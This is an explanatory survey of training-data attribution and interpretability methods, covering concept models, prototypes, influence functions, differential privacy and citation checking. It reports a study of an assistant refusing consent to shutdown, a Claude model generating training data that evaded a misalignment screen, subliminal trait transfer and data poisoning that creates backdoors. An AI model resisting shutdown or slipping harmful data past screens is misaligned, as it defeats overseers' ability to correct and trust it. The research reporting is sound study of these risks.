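The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as a field of science or a tone of voice. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the network develops during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Each token's score is a linear function of h, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time, so a person could read the whole list.

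The search for training text is a separate process.

1. In advance, another model converts each of about 11 billion chunks of training text into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. A chunk is usually a few sentences long. The model that does this is a modified version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small network for comparing texts.
2. When Steerling-8B has written an answer, the program divides it into chunks, runs each one back through Steerling-8B and averages the hidden states over the chunk's tokens. The result is one list of 4,096 numbers per chunk.
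3. A small network converts the 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so that they can be compared with the stored embeddings.
4. An approximate search returns the training chunks with the most similar embeddings.

The third step considerably weakens the connection to Steerling-8B. Guide Labs trained the small network to reproduce the embedding that the Qwen-based model would give the same chunk of text. If it did so perfectly, an auditor could get the same search results by giving the answer's text to the Qwen-based model, without using Steerling-8B. The results would be the same even if a human had written the text. They would show which training text is close in meaning to the answer, as measured by the Qwen-based model.

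Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful if its similarity scores reflect the model's own representations, and that using the same network for encoding and prediction ensures this. But their pipeline used a different model to encode the corpus, a mismatch they acknowledge when explaining why the third step is necessary.

Averaging also causes a problem when a chunk of an answer describes a drug correctly but gives the wrong dose. The whole chunk has a single embedding, so the search will probably return passages about the drug, and the reader may take them as support for the dose.

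### Claims about what drove the output

Guide Labs said in its February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that it could trace any group of output tokens to the training data that "drove the output". The demonstration on the same page was weaker, showing only how the concepts in a chunk were distributed across sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. This breakdown describes where a topic occurs in the corpus, and it would be similar for any answer on that topic.

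In the later, more careful paper, Madsen and colleagues write that they don't claim to measure training influence, and they call the search a scalable proxy for it. Yet they also introduce the search as a way of finding the "most influential" training examples. Their one accuracy figure for the index is 96.8%. To get it, they searched for each of 1,000 chunks already in the index and counted how often the chunk itself appeared among the top ten results. The figure shows that compressing the embeddings did little damage to the search, but it doesn't measure training influence.

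The claims about concepts have a firmer basis, since the concepts take part in the prediction. However, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected to how Guide Labs trained the model to make its concept activations agree with labels. The post compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the expected signals while making its decisions by other means. The post suggested that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

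The architecture resolves part of this objection. Each concept's contribution is one term in the sum that gives the token's score, so removing it changes the score by exactly that amount. The objection still applies in two other forms.

The first concerns how much of the prediction goes through named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of each prediction on average, and the announcement gave a figure of over 84%. The paper's formula counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the result would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though only an eighth of the total came from named concepts.

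The second is that a name may not describe everything its concept does. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would be correct, but an auditor looking for gender bias would see nothing suspicious in the list. Training includes measures to reduce leakage, such as sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the labeled ones. To check the names, another language model rated how well the tokens promoted by each concept in a sample matched that concept's label. The average was 3.77 out of 5, so the names are informative but imperfect.

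Guide Labs also tested whether the concepts can control the output. It added a concept's vector to the hidden states and had a language model rate how strongly the concept came through in the text, from 0 to 2. At the end of the main training run, the average was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without the intervention and 0.91 when the concept was described in the prompt instead. But the intervention made the text less fluent and worked poorly for less frequent concepts. Roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to these interventions, which raised the score to 1.25. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher score is weaker evidence that the same concepts were driving the output when nobody intervened.

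### Prototypes inside the prediction

A prototype model goes further toward putting training examples into the prediction itself. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, PRISM, developed at Harvard and Guide Labs. PRISM has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, each the same length as the network's final hidden state. The largest models have 16,384 of them.

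For each next token, PRISM compares the hidden state z with every prototype and keeps the most similar ones, 32 in the largest models. It weights each by its similarity and adds them up. A residual r again holds whatever the sum fails to capture. If W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into token scores, the scores are

W r + Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ),

where pᵢ is an active prototype and aᵢ is its weight. The term W pᵢ is the same in every context, so each prototype has a fixed list of tokens that it makes more likely.

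In one example, a small model trained on simple children's stories continues a text saying that something broken "can be fixed with a little". One active prototype, which seems to represent common phrases, favors "bit". Another favors "help", "work" and "fix", and a third favors "love", "care" and "kindness". The reader can see how much each prototype contributed to every candidate word.

To keep the prototypes close to real text, the training pulls each prototype toward the nearest hidden state in the current batch of text, and each hidden state toward its nearest prototype. Without this pull, the prototype that contributed most to the word "cake" in one story also favored "tiger", "gorilla" and "cat". With it, the leading prototype favored "pastry", "batter" and "dessert". The prototypes carry most of the prediction in these small models. Removing them raised the model's error on new text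 by about 8.1, compared with 0.6 for removing the residual. (The measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which normally stood at 1.25.)

PRISM therefore uses its prototypes to make the prediction, but not the training passages shown next to them. A prototype is more like the center of a cluster than a stored example, and Ley and colleagues chose not to require each one to match a real passage. The displayed passages are those whose hidden states lie closest to the prototype. They may not be the ones that influenced it most, because its final position also depends on how well it helped predict tokens throughout training. In kNN-LM, by contrast, the calculation uses each listed neighbor directly.

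One test question was what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb giving similar light, and PRISM selected "white light". After Ley and colleagues fitted a small add-on that adjusts the influence of active prototypes, the answer changed to "heat", which is correct. The display then showed web passages explaining that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. A search program found these passages afterward, but a reader could easily assume that the model had used them to answer.

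### The cost in quality and the test of attribution

Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models and PRISM models of the same size on the same amount of text. The table gives their average accuracy across seven sets of test questions and their perplexity on new text.

| Training text (10 billion tokens) | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
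|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% | 15.5 | 17.9 |

PRISM had worse perplexity in every comparison and lower accuracy in all but one. The exceptional run used more prototypes than the smaller FineWeb-Edu models, with fewer active at a time, which may partly explain its result. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. All of these models are tiny compared with 2026 assistants, so the size of the gap at full scale is unknown.

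The same team tested whether prototypes can help find influential training examples. They estimated how each training example would affect an answer through the prototypes alone, holding the residual fixed. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from EK-FAC, an established method for estimating influence over a whole network. The rankings overlapped substantially, and the prototype method was 470 times faster once it had stored a summary of each example. But the test covered only five query texts and one 124-million-parameter model, trained on children's stories. Ley and colleagues also treat EK-FAC as a strong reference, not as the truth. A direct test of whether the top-ranked examples caused an answer would be to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. The team leaves retraining studies to future work.

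In another experiment, Ley and colleagues found 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them while the model generated text. A language model rated the amount of such content from 0 to 2, and the average over 50,000 pairs of texts fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with no loss of quality. Suppression removes these prototypes' contribution to the token scores, but the sexual content in the training data also shaped the rest of the network's weights, and that effect remains. Ley and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they describe this kind of suppression as "effectively removing the impact of given data subsets".

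### Who can search the training text

Each of these systems needs the training corpus. OLMoTrace can't find a match in a document missing from its index, and the passages shown for Steerling-8B or PRISM are only the closest among those the developer searched. Liu and colleagues note that any company with its model's full training data could run OLMoTrace on it, but that companies often keep this data to themselves. If a company ran the search privately and published the results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had left documents out.

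The Gemini app can compare parts of an answer with Google Search results. These results may help a user check a fact, but they don't show what the model learned from. Liu and colleagues point out that search results change constantly and differ from Gemini's training data.

An outsider can rebuild OLMoTrace's index and repeat a search, because Ai2 publishes the data from every stage of the OLMo models' training as well as their weights, and the core of OLMoTrace is open source. Many developers call a model open when they have published only its weights, but tracing also requires the training data.

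Steerling-8B comes close. Guide Labs released its base model's weights and code, and Madsen and colleagues name the collections in its training text. About 84% of the initial training data came from Nemotron-CC-HQ, a public collection of filtered web pages and synthetic questions and answers based on them. To repeat the company's search, an outsider would also need either its index (808 gigabytes for the initial training data) or enough computing power to embed 11 billion chunks again. The PRISM models were also trained on public collections, but the Nemotron-CC version used a sample with code and scientific text added, so an auditor would need that exact mixture.

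Outsiders can check that a passage is in a published corpus, but to confirm that the model trained on that corpus and nothing else, they would generally have to repeat the training. Otherwise, they have to trust the developer. Publishing the corpus can also harm other people. Liu and colleagues warn that a tool like OLMoTrace makes it easier to find copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content in the training data. A developer could instead let an auditor search a private corpus under contract, but the public would then have to rely on the auditor's report.

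## Influence functions: estimating which training examples caused an output

Deleting a document and retraining the model would show whether the document had caused an answer. Nobody can do this for every document in a large language model's training data, because there are billions of them and each test requires a full training run. Training-data attribution estimates the result without retraining. Its best-known tool is the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

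### From retraining to a formula

Training adjusts a model's weights to minimize its average loss on the training examples. The loss on a text is high when the model assigns low probability to its words. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a training example z contributed to a false sentence z′ that an assistant wrote. The leave-one-out effect is the loss on z′ after retraining without z, minus the original model's loss on z′. If the effect is positive, removing z makes the false sentence less likely, so z supported it.

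*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation of this effect in four steps. Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and n is the number of training examples.

1. Give z an adjustable extra weight ε in the average loss. At ε = 0 nothing changes, and at ε = −1/n the example drops out.
2. At the weights that minimize the loss, its slope is zero in every direction. The average gradient plus ε∇L(z) therefore equals zero, where a gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.
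3. When ε changes slightly, the best weights have to move to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z). The matrix H, called the Hessian, records how the average training loss curves.
4. Multiplying by the gradient for z′ converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on z′. Multiplying by −1/n then gives the effect of removing z.

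The result is

effect of removing z on the loss for z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The training gradient, ∇L(z), measures how much the loss on the training example z changes as each weight changes. The query gradient, ∇L(z′), measures the same for the false sentence z′. Their product is large when a change that helps the model predict z would also help it predict z′. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training data. Removing z moves the weights much further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because moving them in a steeply curved direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

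We can check the approximation on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing 6 shifts θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The correct value is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The estimate is poor because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift would be off by only 0.1%.

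### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. A matrix that size is far too large to store, let alone invert.

A common shortcut, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million. EK-FAC, the reference method for the PRISM prototypes, adds a correction to K-FAC. Cruder methods leave out the Hessian and just compare the two gradients.

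Corpus size is now a bigger obstacle than model size. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ran several of these methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. But its speed tests scored only 512 training sequences per run, and a full search needs a gradient for every sequence in the corpus. Researchers usually score only a sample of the corpus, so they may miss the most influential text.

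### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training ended at the single lowest point of the loss, with the loss curving upward from there in every direction. This is usually false for neural networks. Many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

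The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant called damping. The formula then works, but it no longer estimates the effect of retraining without z. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that it instead approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model for z, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs. They expect this to miss important events in training, such as a network reorganizing how it represents its inputs.

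Even the exact leave-one-out effect can mislead. Retraining with a different random seed also changes a model's answers, and one document's effect may be too small to distinguish from that noise. Also, if fifty web pages make the same false claim, deleting any one may change almost nothing, so each page would get a score near zero even if the fifty together caused the error.

### Anthropic's study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

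Before 2023, researchers had computed influence functions only for models with up to 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used EK-FAC to compute them for models with up to 52 billion.

One query was a conversation in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages were about unrelated subjects, such as bishops in colonial America, and shared only words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave a computer named Hal behind, and another described a man close to death in a desert. For programming, mathematics and text in other languages, the larger models' most influential passages also had related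 ideas instead of shared words.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that models produce such role-play by imitating similar behavior in their training data, not through sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was spread over many training sequences, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of documents. A list of the ten most influential passages therefore accounts for only part of an answer's origins.

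Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence. A training sequence had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero. An auditor who found a document stating the right fact could therefore be wrong to assume that it had helped the model answer a question that presented the fact in the opposite order.

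These results are suggestive, but nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the Hal scene to see whether it would still object to being shut down. People also easily find a theme in a list of passages once they know the query. Grosse and colleagues checked that EK-FAC approximated the adjusted quantity well, but did not establish how well that quantity reflects real training. They searched only a fraction of the training data and examined only some of the network's layers. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they computed the influences on a pretrained model, which lacked the later training that shapes how an assistant behaves.

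### Removing the data and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the missing experiment on a small scale. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their four-step test covered four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

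1. Find and remove the training sentences that contain the property, whether a grammatical pattern or a fact.
2. Train one model on all the text and another on the text that remains.
3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong. These are the items for which the removed sentences evidently mattered.
4. Compute influence scores for about five million training sentences, including some or all of the removed ones, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

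Each test item pairs a correct sentence with one or more wrong versions. To isolate the property, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on a wrong version. The table gives the highest precision among the three influence methods they tried, where precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property.

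| Property | Correct and wrong versions | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Question structure | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
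| Facts, Wikipedia | Same type | 26% |

BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on question structure. It did worse on the other properties. For facts, this was partly because subtracting the wrong version of a statement left it with little to search for except the name of the right answer. Its results improved substantially when it searched for the correct statement alone.

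An auditor investigating a real answer usually won't have a matched pair of correct and incorrect sentences. For facts and two of the grammatical patterns, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as using a pair. It wasn't enough for reflexive pronouns or for words that need a negative.

Many sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". The 30% figure therefore understates how useful the list would be to a linguist, though a reader would need to know linguistics to see why such a sentence was listed.

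### Why facts are harder to trace

Removing the supporting sentences had surprisingly little effect on how many facts the models got right. The test used facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the training text. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of these 3,221 facts right, and removing the sentences lowered that figure by 3.2 percentage points. For the model trained on openly licensed text, the figure fell by 3.7 points from 18.8%.

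The net figures understate how much changed, because gains offset some of the losses. The model trained on the full Wikipedia got roughly 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model, trained without the supporting sentences, missed 261 of those. But the filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had missed. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. The filtered model still got about 400 of the 660 right without any of the sentences the filter had caught. It may have inferred them from related facts or guessed a common answer, or the filter may have missed some supporting sentences.

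For the facts that did depend on the removed text, the sentences with the highest influence scores mostly contained only part of the evidence. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were sentences without a verb, such as the place and date at the start of a news report. The researchers attribute these verbless sentences to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives extra weight to names in very short sentences.

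A sentence that mentions Paris but not France may be a real cause of the model's output, even if it looks like a mistake to someone who wants a source, because a model that reads "Paris" thousands of times becomes more likely to produce the word. The filter had removed many but not all sentences naming just one of the entities, while the scoring counted only sentences naming both as hits. We therefore can't tell from the 26% figure how often the influence scores were wrong and how often the model had learned the fact from scattered mentions. Neither explanation would help an auditor who needs a document that states the fact.

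Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, a single architecture and one random seed, so the percentages may not hold for larger assistants. The experiment still gives better evidence about accuracy than reading a list of influential passages, because the researchers knew which text they had removed.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of unknown sources by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns one made-up value, so only those documents could have taught the model the answers. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the true sources appeared among the top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant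 documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. With the usual loss, a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, and the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. They switched to the loss −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes this factor, and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one hard case, this raised the share of true sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Invented functions are easier to isolate than ordinary knowledge, but the new loss also improved results on an existing benchmark of facts, where they retrained models to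 check the rankings.

### Different methods, different lists

Auditors can choose from dozens of attribution methods, and the choice affects which documents look responsible for an output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve of them on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Some use gradients, while others compare the model's hidden states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between types was low and varied by task, but was similar across models.

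Earlier studies found that methods needing little compute did about as well as those needing much more at tasks such as finding the source of a fact. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on which of two documents is more relevant without agreeing on the whole ranking. That may be enough for choosing training data, but it is a weak basis for attributing an output to a particular document. A developer who could choose the method after seeing the results could choose the list of documents it preferred. An audit would therefore need to fix the method in advance, as it would fix the scoring rule for conformal prediction.

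Some newer methods, called trajectory-based, follow the training run instead of working backward from the finished weights. They start at the update that used an example and estimate how the example's contribution to that update carried through all later ones. They don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods by leaving an example out of one update and rerunning the rest of training.

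Earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. Correcting for this helped in every setting. For a small GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. On Llama 3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 when the updates were very small, but the corrected method reached only 0.28 when they were twelve times larger. Errors also accumulated over longer runs, which is discouraging for pretraining, where a document may be used hundreds of thousands of updates before training ends.

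The experiment measures the effect of skipping an example once, with every other update using the same data as before. This is narrower than testing whether the assistant would have made an error if it had never seen a document, particularly if copies appeared elsewhere. The method also requires the developer's record of which examples went into which update, and saved copies of the model and the optimizer's settings. Publishing the weights and the corpus, as many open projects do, wouldn't be enough.

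### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

If influence scores identify causes, deleting the highest-scoring examples should change the model's behavior in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question nobody can answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most encouraged or discouraged abstention, then retrained each model after deleting those examples or doubling their weight, changing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time.

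The effects were weak, inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't produce the expected pattern either. The researchers then kept the instructions in the selected examples but rewrote the responses to either decline to answer or answer confidently. This had a much larger and more consistent effect, and worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

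The scores were therefore useful for choosing where to intervene. But the formula estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, and that prediction failed. Rewriting a response adds new information to the training data, so its success doesn't show that the original response caused the behavior.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on a 160-million-parameter model in which deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with harmless ones that shared common words or contained a few unusual tokens. Penalizing small groups of influential tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of four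 to ten. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of data are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

A person may see the right examples and still not recognize the problem, contrary to what we've assumed so far. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described such a case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the training data never mentioned animals.

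The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%. The original experiments also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

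An influence score doesn't depend on whether an example looks relevant, so it could in principle flag such data. But an auditor couldn't confirm by reading the flagged number sequences that they had taught the model anything about wolves. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. They also cite earlier work in which a student model inherited unwanted traits from its teacher even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them.

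Ordinary-looking prose can also carry such a signal. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues ran a stress test at Anthropic (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) in which a Claude model eventually produced training data that passed an automated screen similar to the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned. The Claude model could practice against the screen, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defenses. Even so, an inspector who finds nothing wrong with the training examples can't conclude that a model trained on them is safe.

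Whether an example is harmful can also depend on the other training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used small models and purpose-built datasets, and found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a backdoor once they added clean, contrasting examples. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In such a case, neither part of the data causes the backdoor alone, so an auditor who tested the poisoned part separately would see little wrong. A leave-one-out score computed on the complete dataset would take the other examples into account, but it still removes only one example at a time.

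### Behavior learned by reinforcement learning

Influence functions suit a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers also train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this kind of training, the model learns mostly from text it wrote itself. If an assistant learns to sound certain when it isn't, the cause may be that a grader scored confident answers higher on thousands of prompts, which would leave no document for an auditor to find.

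The counterfactual is also harder to define. Removing one prompt early in training would change the model slightly, which would change the answers it wrote later and therefore the examples it learned from. A score computed from the recorded answers leaves out this effect. The dattri-LLM software can collect gradients during reinforcement learning, so researchers can calculate which recorded answers pushed the model toward a behavior. But to find out whether the grader was responsible, they would have to change it and run the training again. An outside auditor would need the prompts, the model's answers, their scores and the grader, which companies have little reason to publish.

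### Bounding influence with differential privacy

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without giving a bound on it. Differential privacy does give one. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

P(model in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, second dataset) + δ.

The developer chooses ε and δ in advance, and smaller values give a tighter bound. The same bound applies to anything computed from the trained model, including an assistant's responses. The standard method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before every update. The guarantee covers every example, including those nobody would think to inspect, and it holds even if training doesn't reach a minimum.

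In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would make a false statement with 1% probability when trained without a given sequence, including that sequence can raise the probability to at most about 7.4%. Training this way reduced the model's quality, which Google described as roughly comparable to that of ordinary models from five years earlier. It also required very large batches of examples, so that the noise didn't drown out what the model was learning.

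The bound weakens quickly when several sequences carry the same information. For five sequences, the multiplier becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which places no useful limit on a statement the model already had a 1% chance of making. A model can therefore still learn a widespread falsehood or prejudice, or a trait spread over thousands of number sequences. Differential privacy also limits only how much one example can change the probability of an error, not how often the model is wrong, so a model that gets half of its answers wrong can satisfy it.

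Checking the guarantee from outside is also difficult. The proof covers the training procedure, and the finished weights don't show whether the developer added the right amount of noise or counted the examples correctly. An auditor would have to examine the code and the training records. With access to the training process, the auditor could also plant distinctive examples and try to detect them in the finished model. This test would disprove the claimed ε if the auditor detected the examples more reliably than that ε allows, but it couldn't prove the claim.

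## Cited answers: whether retrieved sources support what assistants say

Influence functions and differential privacy concern training data, which outsiders can rarely obtain. In retrieval grounding, a system fetches documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them, usually with citations. When an assistant cites web pages it found this way, anyone can open them.

### From a request to a cited answer

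Suppose a user asks what year the US Supreme Court decided Brown v. Board of Education. An assistant with a search tool typically answers in five steps.

1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from its training alone.
2. If it searches, it writes one or more short queries.
3. A search engine returns a list of pages or passages.
4. The system adds their text to the model's input, next to the question. The model may then search again with a more specific query.
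5. The model writes the answer, including markers that the software displays as links.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare answering with retrieved text to an open-book exam. The retrieved text changes the model's next-token probabilities and can contain facts more recent than the training data. But the model's weights still contribute to every token, and the procedure doesn't prevent the model from writing a statement that appears in none of the retrieved pages.

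Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. The citations may still help a reader check it.

Models also differ in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 requests. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. An answer written without a search has no retrieved sources, so a guarantee about citations may not cover most of an assistant's answers.

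### Four properties of a citation

A citation can lead to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence it's attached to. An auditor therefore has to check four properties separately.

| Property | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | A program requests the page | Some sites block programs, and pages disappear |
| The source is on topic | A person or a model compares the page with the claim | A page can be on topic and still be useless as evidence |
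| The source supports the claim | A person or a model reads the page closely | Careful readers sometimes disagree |
| The model used the source | An experimenter changes the source and runs the model again | Outsiders seldom control what the model retrieves |

A program can determine with certainty whether a quoted passage appears at the stated place. If a system stores its sources and gives the position of each quotation, the program can compare the two texts character by character. Anthropic sells developers a citation feature that returns such positions.

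An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. For example, a trial report might state that "no serious interactions occurred" just after explaining that patients took half the usual dose. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked excerpts that two research systems had copied from web pages. About 4% of the excerpts from one system and 6% from the other lacked context that readers needed.

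A page supports a claim if it gives a reader enough to conclude that the claim is true. Hirsch and colleagues had people sort 50 sentences from research reports into six categories, such as "no issues" and "hallucination". A model judge chose the same category as the people for 76% of the sentences. Any published support rate that relies on a model judge has this kind of error, and the human labels aren't perfect either.

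A model has used a source only if the source affected what it wrote, so this is a causal question, like whether a training document caused an answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the sentence from memory and cite a retrieved page that supports it. That citation would be unfaithful because the page had no effect on the sentence, but a reader could not detect this by checking the citation.

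### Citations in everyday conversations

Amani and colleagues studied citations in real use, whereas most tests use questions that researchers chose. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 people, who requested their own records from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek under European data protection law and donated them. ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations. The records include search results as well as answers, so the researchers could check whether pages that the assistant found but didn't cite supported its answers.

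Invented web addresses were rare. The researchers classified an address as invented if the site reported that the page didn't exist and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. About 2% of ChatGPT's citations met this definition, as did a smaller share of citations from each of the other three platforms. These figures may be too high. Of the 3,277 ChatGPT addresses classified as invented, 3,190 had come from the search engine, so many probably belonged to real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them. The check was inconclusive for roughly another 10% of ChatGPT's citations, for example because a site blocked the automated check.

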